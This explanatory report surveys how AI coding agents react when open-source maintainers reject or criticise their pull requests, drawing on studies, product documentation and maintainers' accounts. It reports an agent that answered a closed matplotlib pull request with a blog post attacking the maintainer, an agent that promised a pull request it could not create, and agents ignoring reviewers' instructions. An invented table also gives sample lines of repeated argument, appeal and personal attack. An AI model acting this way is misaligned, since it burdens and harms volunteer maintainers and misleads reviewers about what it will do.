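# How coding agents respond to rejection in open-source collaboration

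## What can an agent do when a project refuses its code?

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it edit code, run commands and post online. Such agents now send large numbers of changes to open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read, copy and alter under a licence. Maintainers, often volunteers, decide what enters a project, and they reject a fair share of what people and agents submit. A person whose change is rejected may let it go, argue, try again or hold a grudge. An agent's model can respond to a rejection only if the rejection is passed on to it, which may not happen.

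### How a contribution travels

Most of the research on agents' contributions looks at GitHub, a website that hosts software projects and the discussion around them. Work there often starts with an issue, a public note describing a bug or a requested change. An outsider who wants to act on it makes a fork, a personal copy of the project. Under what GitHub's *Pull requests* calls the fork and pull model, people don't need the project's permission to change their own fork, so strangers can start work without asking. The contributor then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that the project can review, merge or close. Its page shows the conversation, a line-by-line view of the changes and the results of automated tests (called CI, for continuous integration). Reviewers comment and the contributor pushes new versions until someone decides whether to merge the change.

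Merging a pull request requires push access, meaning the right to change the project's own copy. Anyone who has it can merge, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, and a project may also close a pull request without merging it. A refusal is any decision not to accept a contribution, whether the maintainer closes it, declines it with reasons or blocks the contributor. Critical review, meaning comments that ask for changes or find fault while the pull request is still open, invites more work. A refusal usually doesn't, though real closing comments can be hard to classify. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected pull requests from coding agents and quote one maintainer who wrote "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Another pointed out that the pull request targeted the wrong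 branch and named the right one. Both comments leave room for another attempt. A third maintainer could not tell what the contribution was and doubted that it belonged in the project at all. Often there is no explanation to interpret, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reason for 67.9% of the refusals in its sample.

Closing a pull request doesn't delete the fork or stop the contributor from opening another pull request right away. People can also keep commenting on the closed one unless a maintainer locks the thread.

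### Who is sending the code

Researchers most often study a vendor's agent that a developer calls for a task. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compares five: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. The developer often belongs to the project that receives the code. For instance, assigning an issue to Copilot requires write access to the repository where it will work, so the person who refuses the code may be the one who requested it.

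A self-running agent acts on a schedule through its own accounts, with little or no human approval of individual actions. OpenClaw is the best-known software for running one. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent responded to a closed pull request at the charting library matplotlib with a blog post attacking the maintainer. Willison thought the agent might well have done this unprompted, but added that an operator (the person or organisation that sets up an agent and is responsible for it) could easily have prompted it. That caveat is worth taking seriously because in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with OpenClaw agents, most of the seemingly autonomous actions still involved some human oversight, such as noticing a failure, restarting a job or telling the bot to check its email.

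Some people post an agent's replies to reviewers under their own names. Krzysztof Kozlowski, who reviews code for the Linux kernel, where contributions travel by email, complains that such replies are "overly long, overly polite" and often miss the point of the reviewer's comment. Maintainers, he writes, have "absolutely ZERO interest in talking to your LLM through you". He doesn't object in this way to Sashiko, an automated tool on the kernel lists, because it identifies itself as a language model and he can ignore it. However, it is hard to tell reliably whether a model wrote a reply. When a colleague doubted that a model had written two replies Kozlowski had linked, he cited another model's analysis, but that analysis did not rule out a knowledgeable engineer using AI to polish a draft.

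A maintainer cannot tell from the account name alone whether a person or an agent wrote a reply. Claude Code can answer review comments through its user's GitHub account, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* says that each such reply is labeled so that reviewers know the agent wrote it.

### How a refusal reaches the model

A language model produces text only when software gives it an input, so an agent can respond to a closed pull request only if the input includes information about the closure. When a maintainer closes a pull request, GitHub records the closure and notifies the accounts and programs that follow the pull request. The agent's scaffold (everything around the model, including instructions, memory, tools, schedules and permissions) has to pick up that notice and let it through any filters the operator has set. The scaffold then starts or resumes a session and puts text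 about the closure into the model's input, which may include the whole thread or only the last comment. The model's output appears in public only if the scaffold gives the model a tool for posting and permission to use it.

Many agents are no longer running when a project refuses their code, because their session ends once the pull request is open. Copilot, for example, opens the pull request, asks for a review and stops. A comment can start a new session only if its writer has write access to the repository. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), a product notice from August of that year, added the requirement that the comment mention @copilot. Under these rules, a maintainer who closes the pull request with a harsh comment that doesn't mention @copilot will get no reply. Copilot also doesn't see anything people add to the original issue after assigning it. It used to start each follow-up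 almost from scratch, exploring the repository again, until GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) introduced memory between sessions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes the effect on developers, who had to watch over agents' pull requests by hand and do the routine upkeep themselves.

When a maintainer's comment does reach the agent, it gets there through a person, a notification or a scheduled check. In the simplest case, the developer reads the comment and either pastes it into a session or mentions the agent to start it.

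Once the operator has turned notifications on, they work without anyone's help. While Devin is tracking a pull request, it answers human comments automatically, unless the organisation has chosen to require a mention. By default it ignores comments from other bots, to avoid endless exchanges, so a closing note from a project's housekeeping bot may never reach the model. Claude Code has a comparable feature for single pull requests. It responds to a reviewer's comment by pushing a fix if one is clear, and asks its user if the comment is ambiguous or touches the architecture. Operators can also build their own trigger. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* lists the closing of a pull request among the events that can start a run. Each event starts a new session, so the agent reads the refusal in a different session from the one in which it wrote the code. The run proceeds without approval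 prompts.

A scheduled check runs without an event to trigger it. In April 2026, OpenClaw's default settings woke the agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention, with an instruction not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a guide to a later version, describes replacing this mechanism with ordinary scheduled jobs, including a "Proactive check" that still runs every 30 minutes. Claude Code can check the current pull request in a loop for review comments, failed tests and merge conflicts, at intervals between a minute and an hour. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, these recurring tasks expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run.

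All of this comes from product documentation, so it shows how vendors intend their agents to behave, and the settings change from month to month. These scaffolds mostly treat incoming text as work to do. For example, *Teaching an AI Agent to Monitor Its Own Pull Requests*, a post on the blog timetobuildbob, describes an autonomous agent that fetches the full thread after each notification and classifies the request as a failed test, a review comment, a design question or an approval. It passes risky cases to a human, but it has no category for a refusal. An agent like this may well label a refusal as a review comment, and the prescribed action for a review comment is to change the code.

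An agent's response to refusal therefore depends on its model, scaffold and operator together. If a maintainer closes a pull request with the words "Not a direction we want", the same model could produce no reply under Copilot's mention rule, a courteous answer within minutes under a scaffold that forwards every comment, or a new pull request overnight if its operator had told it to keep going until something merges. Someone reading the thread on GitHub sees only the result, and can't tell whether a silent model received the refusal and didn't act on it or never received it.

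### From silence to attack

An agent's possible responses form a rough scale, from those that require nothing more of the maintainer to those that do harm. In the invented example below, a maintainer has declined an agent's proposal to add a cache to a small date-parsing library.

| Response | What happens | Invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing follows the maintainer's comment | (The thread ends at "Closing this, thanks.") |
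| Withdrawal | The agent accepts the decision and drops the change | "Understood. I won't pursue this further." |
| Revision | The agent changes the code to meet the criticism | "I've removed the cache and kept only the bug fix." |
| One reasoned objection | The agent raises a relevant fact once and leaves the decision to the project | "My benchmark used the wrong parser; here is the corrected one, in case it matters." |
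| Repeated argument | The agent presses the same case again | "As my previous three comments show, the cache is clearly faster." |
| Resubmission | The agent opens a new pull request with much the same change | "New pull request: Speed up date parsing (v2)" |
| Appeal elsewhere | The agent takes the dispute to other people or another site | "Can another maintainer overrule this closure?" |
| Attack on a person | The agent targets the maintainer's character or motives | "He rejects good code because he feels threatened by it." |

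Where a response falls on the scale depends on what the maintainer said. Critical review asks for revision, but after a flat refusal a revision just gives the maintainer more to read. Resubmission is fine when a maintainer has asked for smaller pull requests or a different branch. Otherwise it evades the decision and counts as escalation, which means answering a refusal with pressure, personal attack or evasion. Even withdrawal can mislead an observer. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* reports that Devin automatically withdraws inactive pull requests, which suggests a rule about elapsed time more than the model's interpretation of a reviewer's comments.

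Calling the last line in the table angry, or the second one gracious, describes the text and implies nothing about feelings in the model that produced it. An agent's apology is likewise text in the form of an apology. Research on tone has the same limit. Watanabe and colleagues used a classifier to sort reviewers' comments as positive, neutral or negative, and they caution that the result reflects linguistic tone and is not a proxy for whether the reviewer accepts the code.

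### What counts as graceful acceptance

An agent that accepts a refusal gracefully stops there, without evading the decision, attacking anyone personally or making more work for the reviewer. It can still raise one reasoned objection through the project's own channel, since maintainers make mistakes and a project can benefit from hearing about them.

The standard for responding to a refusal comes from advice to human contributors. When a maintainer respectfully declines valid code, CSS-Tricks, a website for web developers, advises the contributor to stop commenting on the pull request and to fork the project if they feel strongly about the feature. A fork takes nothing from the maintainer. MDN's *Open source etiquette* gives the broader rule, "Make progress, not noise", and asks contributors not to make other people's jobs harder.

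Politeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for grace under this definition. Kozlowski complains about replies that are excessively polite and still take up his time. Watanabe and colleagues measured the politeness of pull request descriptions by counting fifteen polite phrases, such as "thank" and "happy to". Cursor's descriptions scored high, yet Cursor also drew the largest share of negative comments from reviewers. This correlation could have many causes, and it concerns descriptions rather than replies to refusal, but it suggests that a count of polite phrases would be a poor measure of grace.

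An agent that stays silent after its pull request is closed fully meets the definition, whatever the reason for its silence. But if the pull request is still open, the reviewer is left waiting for an answer and eventually has to clear up an abandoned proposal.

### Refusing the code or refusing the contributor

Sometimes a maintainer objects to the sender rather than the change. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* has a category for this, "No AI confidence", which occurred only among agents' pull requests. LLVM, a large compiler project, has written a version of this objection into policy. It bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval. It also bars AI tools from fixing issues labeled "good first issue", the usual mark for tasks suited to newcomers, even if the patch is flawless.

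Revising the code cannot overcome this kind of refusal, because the project objects to who wrote it. Arguing that the code is good doesn't address that objection either, as when the matplotlib agent demanded that the maintainer judge the code and not the coder. The outcome can change if a human takes on a different role. LLVM, for example, accepts documentation drafted by a language model if a contributor checks it for correctness and edits it before posting. Someone who pastes the agent's next attempt into the project unread adds their name but no review, so the maintainer is again arguing with a machine through a person.

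## How often are agents' contributions refused, and on what grounds?

According to the counts in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, popular GitHub projects rejected a little under a quarter of the coding agents' pull requests that they closed in the first seven months of 2025. The rate ranged from 14% for OpenAI Codex to 45% for GitHub Copilot. The average overstates how often a maintainer reviewed an agent's code and rejected it, because researchers count any pull request closed without merging as rejected, even if its own author closed it or a bot closed it after a week of inactivity.

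### What AIDev contains

Most of the figures come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests written by coding agents on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan assembled the first release, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), by searching for marks that each product leaves. Devin has its own bot account, Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches whose names begin with the product's name, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The release described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Most researchers use a curated part of it, with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that have more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). This part includes reviews, comments and event histories. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of fixes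 for slow code, uses a larger version that runs to 24 October 2025 and adds Google's agent Jules.

A search for signs of agents misses those that leave none in the places searched. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, looked for such agents in pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. They collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 and checked every commit (a saved set of changes) for traces of an agent. In 27,842 of the pull requests, 2.6 times the number openly labelled as agent work, only the commits showed an agent's involvement. Work without any trace is still counted as human.

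AIDev also leaves out private projects, and its agents are now more than a year old. Its searches target vendors' products, so they would normally miss a self-running OpenClaw agent like the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, which limits the dataset's use for studying conflict.

### Why the rates differ

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) counts the outcomes of the 8,106 bug fixes in the curated part of AIDev. The table compares its counts with those for all kinds of task in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, excluding pull requests that were still open.

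| Author | Closed pull requests, all tasks | Share refused, all tasks | Share refused, bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 28.7% | 27.5% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 44.5% | 55.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| People | 6,149 | 17.4% | not counted |

Codex accounted for two-thirds of the agents' closed pull requests, so any overall refusal rate mostly reflects Codex's results. When Codex is excluded, the share of pull requests refused rises from 23% to 42%.

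Part of the gap in merge rates between agents probably comes from who opens the pull request. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, and according to Qi and colleagues that developer usually merges the result too. Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, so somebody else has to accept their work. Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 86.6% of pull requests when a developer pushed Copilot's commits, against 70.3% when Copilot opened them itself. Presumably developers discard some of the bad work before anyone else sees it. But Claude Code's merge rate hardly differed between the two arrangements, so this can't be the whole explanation.

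Many of these pull requests were never judged by strangers. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, traced who had launched the agents in 317 repositories. Project owners or members launched 43.8% of the pull requests, collaborators or earlier contributors launched 32.1%, and outsiders launched only 3.7%. Russo could not identify who launched the rest, nearly all of which came from Devin. Across the curated dataset, 57.7% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes.

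Refusal rates also vary by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Reviewers can check a reworded paragraph by reading it, but they have to measure a claimed speed-up. Qi and colleagues reran 23 refused performance fixes and confirmed the claimed improvement in 6. Under a stricter test, 12 of 30 merged fixes fell short of their claims or showed no significant gain. A project's decision to merge or refuse a change therefore doesn't prove whether the code works as described.

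Rejection also varies by project. Russo studied 280 repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, and found that the tendency to reject varied more across repositories for agents' work, with 2.39 times the variance. Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in performance fixes. Projects that had merged few earlier agent pull requests accepted 33%, while those that had merged nearly all of them accepted 84%.

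Differences between projects can reverse a comparison between agents and humans. In Barrak and colleagues' data, projects merged 87.4% of the unlabelled agent pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones, but developers tended to use agents in projects that merge most of what they receive from anyone. Within the same project, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for unlabelled agent work than for human work, and 10.4 points lower for openly labelled agent work.

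### One set of refusals, several rates

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that projects rejected 46.41% of agents' bug fixes. Alam and colleagues put the share closed without merging at 26.1%. Both figures come from the curated part of AIDev and include the same 1,497 refusals.

The rates differ because the teams counted different sets of fixes. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex because they could not systematically identify its part in a fix. Their total of 3,225 also matches the number of closed fixes in the other team's table, so it excludes open ones. Adding the 543 open fixes lowers the rate to 39.7%. Then adding Codex, which had many fixes and few refusals, lowers it to 26.1%. An average of the two published rates would not be the rate for any actual group of pull requests.

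Several studies of the reasons for refusal also drew their samples from the same 33,596 pull requests, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The studies also weight the agents differently. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* sampled 109 refused pull requests from each agent. That was all of Claude Code's refusals but a small share of Codex's roughly 3,000, and the two samples count equally in the results.

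### The grounds for refusal

Of the 600 refused pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 562 were still accessible. The largest group, 228 (38% of the 600), had closed without any meaningful human response. Another 188 (31%) were unsuitable for the project whatever the quality of their code. Of those, 142 duplicated another pull request, and only 24 proposed a feature that maintainers said they didn't want. Faults in the code accounted for 133 (22%), mostly failed automated tests. In the remaining 13, the agent had not followed a reviewer's instructions or had run into a legal obstacle, such as an unsigned contributor agreement.

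A closed pull request is weak evidence that the agent did bad work. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests, 353 refused and 364 merged, all with a human comment and from projects with at least 500 stars. In 35.7% of the refusals, they saw clear signs that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's report that the change didn't work. In 31.2%, the cause lay in the project's workflow, for example when another change had replaced the pull request or someone had opened it only as a test. (*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* quotes one person who did this: "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this.") They found no observable reason for the other 33.1%. Merges were ambiguous too, since in 15.4% of them a reviewer had asked the agent for changes or added commits before merging.

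Open distrust of AI-written code is rare in this data. "No AI confidence", one of seven agent-only reasons in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, accounts for one of 545 agent refusals. The human comparison group had 109 refusals, so a reason this uncommon could easily be missing from it by chance. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused agent pull requests by hand and found 4, all openly labelled, that maintainers had closed explicitly because an agent was involved.

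### Contributions that maintainers call slop

Maintainers call low-value, machine-generated contributions "AI slop", and some put the term in a pull request's title or labels, which makes their objections to AI much easier to find. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for titles and labels with words such as "slop" and "ai spam". After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 accounts in 76 repositories.

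The earliest pull request marked as "slop" dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were never more than five a month. The count then rose to 13 in September 2025, 50 in October and 342 in May 2026, and stayed near that level until the data end in July. Some of this growth may reflect the spread of the word "slop" itself. The totals are a lower bound, though, because they omit projects that use a different word or close such pull requests without marking them. Two repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python library Click, supplied about 42% of the cases.

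Maintainers merged 11 of the labeled pull requests (0.6%) and closed half of the others within about six hours. Maintainers seldom apply such a label to something they mean to accept, so this merge rate doesn't represent agents' contributions in general. They may also apply it to poor work by inexperienced people, so the label doesn't prove that a machine wrote the code. The median labeled pull request changed 37 lines in two files. Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the outset in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. Only 4.1% of contributors protested against the label or the closure, but Raskin and colleagues did not separate people from agents.

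Where maintainers gave a reason, it often had little to do with a specific fault in the code. They cited the project's AI policy 141 times and the contributor's profile, such as a new account opening many pull requests at once, 82 times. In 117 cases the only reason they gave was that the contribution looked AI-generated. They pointed to an incorrect fix 64 times and to a failed build 42 times. Distrust hardly appears in AIDev, but this difference can't show that attitudes changed over time, because AIDev mostly records insiders using agents in 2025, whereas Raskin and colleagues selected pull requests that had already annoyed someone.

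### Refusals without a reason

Estimates of how many refusals come without a reason vary enormously.

| Study | Refusals examined | Share with no reason found |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | 545 by agents, 109 by people | 69.0% for agents, 62.4% for people |
| Qi and colleagues | 480 performance fixes | 61% |
| Barrak and colleagues | 3,002 infrastructure changes | 54.0% unlabelled, 75.4% labelled |
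| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes | 49.3% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353, all with human comments | 33.1% |
| Raskin and colleagues | 1,779 flagged as slop | about 25% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | 4.0% |

Some of the variation comes from the samples. Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests on which no person commented, which removed many of those closed without explanation. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers closed 439 of 1,779 flagged pull requests without giving a reason, although they describe this as most of them. Of those 439, 339 came from the two largest repositories.

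The gap between 49.3% and 4.0% is harder to explain, because both teams read bug fixes from the same dataset. Codex is not the cause, since without it the share with no stated reason in Alam and colleagues' sample is still only 13 of 235. The two teams must have coded what they read differently. Alam and colleagues spent about 100 hours on the task, followed links to find out whether another pull request had solved the problem, and kept separate categories for reviews that never began or never finished. With enough time, researchers can evidently work out many reasons that maintainers did not write down. In Abujadallah and colleagues' study, the two annotators initially disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases.

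An agent is usually in a worse position than that researcher. If its scaffold passes on only the closing notice and the comments, the model gets no explanation for roughly half or more of the refusals in the broader samples. Abujadallah and colleagues attributed 23 of their 306 refusals to failures of the agent itself, including one after a Devin session had apparently died. A scaffold that also fetched test results and linked issues could recover some of the missing reasons, but the agent would learn nothing about its code from many of them. A duplicate shows that it should look for existing work before starting, and a closure for inactivity may only mean that nobody had time to review the change.

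Maintainers close people's contributions without explanation almost as often as agents', so agents are not being singled out, and asking for a reason every time would create more work for maintainers. An agent may therefore have to accept a refusal without knowing the reason. If its instructions tell it to keep revising until it has dealt with the maintainer's objection, an unexplained closure leaves it guessing at what to fix, when the project may simply not want the change.

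## What do agents usually do after refusal or critical review?

Judging by GitHub commits and comments, agents usually revise their code or stop responding after critical review. It is much easier to tell from these records whether an agent acted than what it wrote. There is also less evidence on refusal than on criticism, because researchers have studied the review itself more than what happens after a project closes the pull request.

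### Going quiet

Researchers use "ghosting" to mean abandoning a pull request after a reviewer has responded. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the AIDev dataset, counting a rejected pull request as ghosted if it had received human feedback and no new commit followed for more than 14 days. Of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, 3.8% were ghosted. Codex had the highest rate, at 10.0%, and Devin the lowest, at 0.9%.

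This is a low rate for a paper whose abstract describes agents as often failing at back-and-forth revision. But agents didn't necessarily act on the feedback in the other 96.2% of cases. The researchers presumably counted only pull requests that stayed open for the two weeks, because agents seldom push commits to closed pull requests, and including those would have made the rate far higher. If so, the count excludes a pull request that a maintainer criticised on Monday and closed on Tuesday, whatever the agent did in between. Pull requests that nobody ever closed are missing too, as Dao and colleagues acknowledge.

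The agent may also go silent because its session has ended and the developer who launched it hasn't restarted it. Usage limits sometimes make following up harder too. Abujadallah and colleagues note that each follow-up to Copilot can count as a new request, which quickly uses up an account's allowance.

Devin's low ghosting rate is probably due in part to a built-in rule that closes its pull requests after a week without activity, with a comment such as "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days". Many therefore close before the 14 days are up. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's sampled refusals, compared with at most 3.7% for any other agent and 2.8% for people. Alam and colleagues found that 27 of Devin's 50 refused bug fixes were closed for inactivity. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the share for Devin's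 security changes was 31.6%.

Automatic withdrawal saves maintainers from having to close abandoned pull requests, but sometimes a pull request stalls because the reviewer stopped responding. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), a study of stalled pull requests in general, attributes 15.4% of cases to an unresponsive author and 14.9% to an unresponsive reviewer. If a reviewer takes two weeks off, Devin could withdraw a useful fix before they return.

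### Revising the code

Agents sometimes act on critical review. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found 28 (7.7%) in which a reviewer gave feedback and the agent alone made the revisions. In another 28, a reviewer added commits before merging. Projects merged 288 (79.1%) with no visible feedback, and the remaining 20 were unclear.

Nearly all of the visible revision involved Copilot and Devin. The table sets Peralta and colleagues' counts beside the figures for ghosting and inactivity.

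| Agent | Ghosting rate | Refusals due to inactivity | Merged after the agent revised | Merged after a reviewer's commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 10.0% | 0.9% | 0 of 167 | 1 of 167 |
| Claude Code | 3.1% | 3.7% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.3% | 0.0% | 13 of 49 | 16 of 49 |
| Devin | 0.9% | 32.1% | 14 of 107 | 11 of 107 |
| Cursor | not reported | 0.9% | 1 of 33 | 0 of 33 |

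Codex opened almost half of the merged pull requests in the sample, and nearly all of them were merged without discussion. The overall figure of 7.7% is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent revises its code when a reviewer asks. When a reviewer got involved, the agent made the changes about as often as the reviewer did. Those changes mostly concerned missing tests, test configuration and project conventions, and seldom the core of the code.

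The zeros for Claude Code are uncertain because they come from only eight pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests needed additional changes. Both results could be right, since the developer who launched the agent may keep improving the code without any visible request from a reviewer.

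Some agents ignore or misunderstand a reviewer's explicit instructions even after several rounds of revision. Ehsani and colleagues put 9 of their 600 refusals in this category. In one, the reviewer insulted Devin over its claim to have "deleted 200 lines". The count is small, but it includes only refusals made mainly for this reason. It would also miss any pull request that was merged after the reviewer gave up on the agent and fixed the code by hand.

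### Longer conversations

People write slightly more comments per conversation when reviewing agents' code than when reviewing each other's. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Conversations averaged 1.76 comments when people reviewed human-written code and 11.8% more when they reviewed agents' code, or about one extra comment for every five conversations.

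In conversations about human-written code, 47.6% led to a related change that survived into the merged code. The figure for agents' code is only 17.5%, but it covers only changes that came directly from the first round of human comments. Zhong and colleagues treat consecutive comments by people as a single round, so a whole discussion between a human author and a reviewer fits into the first round, whereas an agent's reply starts a new one. Two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued past the first round. Of the third that ended there, about half had produced a change, which is close to the human figure.

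Related changes became rarer in later rounds of discussion. In a 16-turn conversation at the Agoric project, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the agent said it would. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it could not create one. The reviewer wanted to be told this "before you offer to do something that you cannot do". Neither reply was rude, but the agent's false promise wasted the reviewer's time.

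Zhong and colleagues identify agents by their account names, so they count code that an agent wrote under a developer's account as human-written. A person reviewed a recognisable agent's code in only 6,519 of the conversations.

### When the agent is the reviewer

Agents also review code, and developers often reject their suggestions. In a sample of 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used review tool, developers rejected 56.3%, accepted 36.4% and discussed the remaining 7.3%. Many of the rejected comments reported problems that didn't exist, repeated something already known or went beyond the scope of the change. Others conflicted with what the developer was trying to do.

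Other measures give very different results. Zhong and colleagues checked whether suggested code ended up in the merged version, and found that developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. A comment counts as resolved when someone marks its discussion as resolved on GitHub, which a developer can do after fixing the problem or deciding to ignore it, so the resolution rate probably overstates agreement.

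Of the 15,652 tool comments that stayed unresolved in Cynthia and colleagues' data, only 1,056 received a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions. In 114 the developer had accepted the suggestion after all, in 112 the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. Only 11 developers dismissed the comment as worthless.

None of these studies records what the tool wrote back. Cynthia and colleagues quote a developer who asked an agent "are you sure?" and told it to check how the project used a file, but they categorised only what the developers wrote in such exchanges. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb label CodeRabbit's replies to people who mention it as "conversational". Their percentages imply about 1,200 such replies among 35,248 CodeRabbit comments on agents' pull requests, but they did not analyse the content. Zhong and colleagues recorded the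 order in which people and agents commented. When a person had answered an agent's review comment, 19.1% of conversations ended in a related code change, compared with 7.2% when the agent had then replied and the person had answered again.

Agents sometimes review pull requests that agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public GitHub events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for the signatures that AI products leave in text and account names. Of the 2.83 million agent pull requests they identified, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review from an agent. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, most commonly Copilot reviewing Codex. Some pull requests had both kinds of review. The number of agent-reviewed pull requests grew from about a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third quarter.

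Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the first AI review typically arrived within minutes, but they did not examine how the authoring agent responded and could not tell whether a person had also reviewed the pull request. Zhong and colleagues provide limited evidence on the response from 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code. In 872 of these, the agent was commenting on its own work. About 31% of the conversations led to a related change, and more than 85% ended after the first review.

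### Replies that people pass on

Some people post machine-written replies under their own names, so the account name doesn't show that a machine wrote them. Maintainers often suspect it anyway. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion, complains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that his review comments often get "what appear to be unedited AI-generated responses within minutes". He learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn much either.

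Lamb objects partly because he can prompt a model himself, so working through a contributor who only relays messages (a "meat proxy", in a phrase he borrows) slows the process and adds nothing. Reviewing newcomers' code used to be worthwhile because some of them learned the project and stayed. Reviewers have no reason to expect that from a contributor who pastes each comment into a chatbot. Krzysztof Kozlowski, the Linux kernel reviewer, makes a similar complaint about the replies he receives by email.

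In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, describes the "Promptsplainer", a contributor who gets a confident explanation from a language model and thinks it outweighs a maintainer's years of experience. When the maintainer points out a flaw, the Promptsplainer copies the comment into the chat session and pastes back the result. De Icaza writes that even an occasional encounter can "fill a maintainer with rage".

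However, de Icaza is much more positive than Lamb about AI contributions in general. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and he thinks their quality has improved dramatically over the past year. He runs his own AI reviews before reading a patch, and if someone disappears after opening an important fix, he may finish it himself. He also argues that AI contributions still come from a person, whom a maintainer can coach, but he is annoyed by contributors who won't try to understand the code.

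Both accounts come from individual maintainers, and neither shows how common relayed replies are. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, suggests why fast answers don't satisfy reviewers. Respondents did not reject pull requests written largely by AI outright, but they wanted a responsive contributor, a clear rationale, evidence of testing, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. A relayed reply is quick, but it doesn't show the reviewer that anyone has understood the criticism or will be around later.

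### The missing evidence on tone

No published study appears to have classified the tone of agents' replies after a project closes their pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues analysed the sentiment of 24,813 comments on agents' pull requests, but they first removed 52,123 records from bot accounts, which would have included many of the agents' own replies. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) examined reviewers' comments and found them mostly neutral, with less anger and disgust towards agents' pull requests than towards people's.

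The closest evidence comes from Raskin and colleagues, who looked at pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop and recorded whether each author protested against the label or the closure. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce). Pull request authors commented little, about 0.4 times per pull request going by the study's averages. Most had only one flagged pull request, which suggests that persistent resubmission was uncommon, although one account had 52. However, a calm correction and an insult would both count as a protest, and many of the authors may have been people rather than agents.

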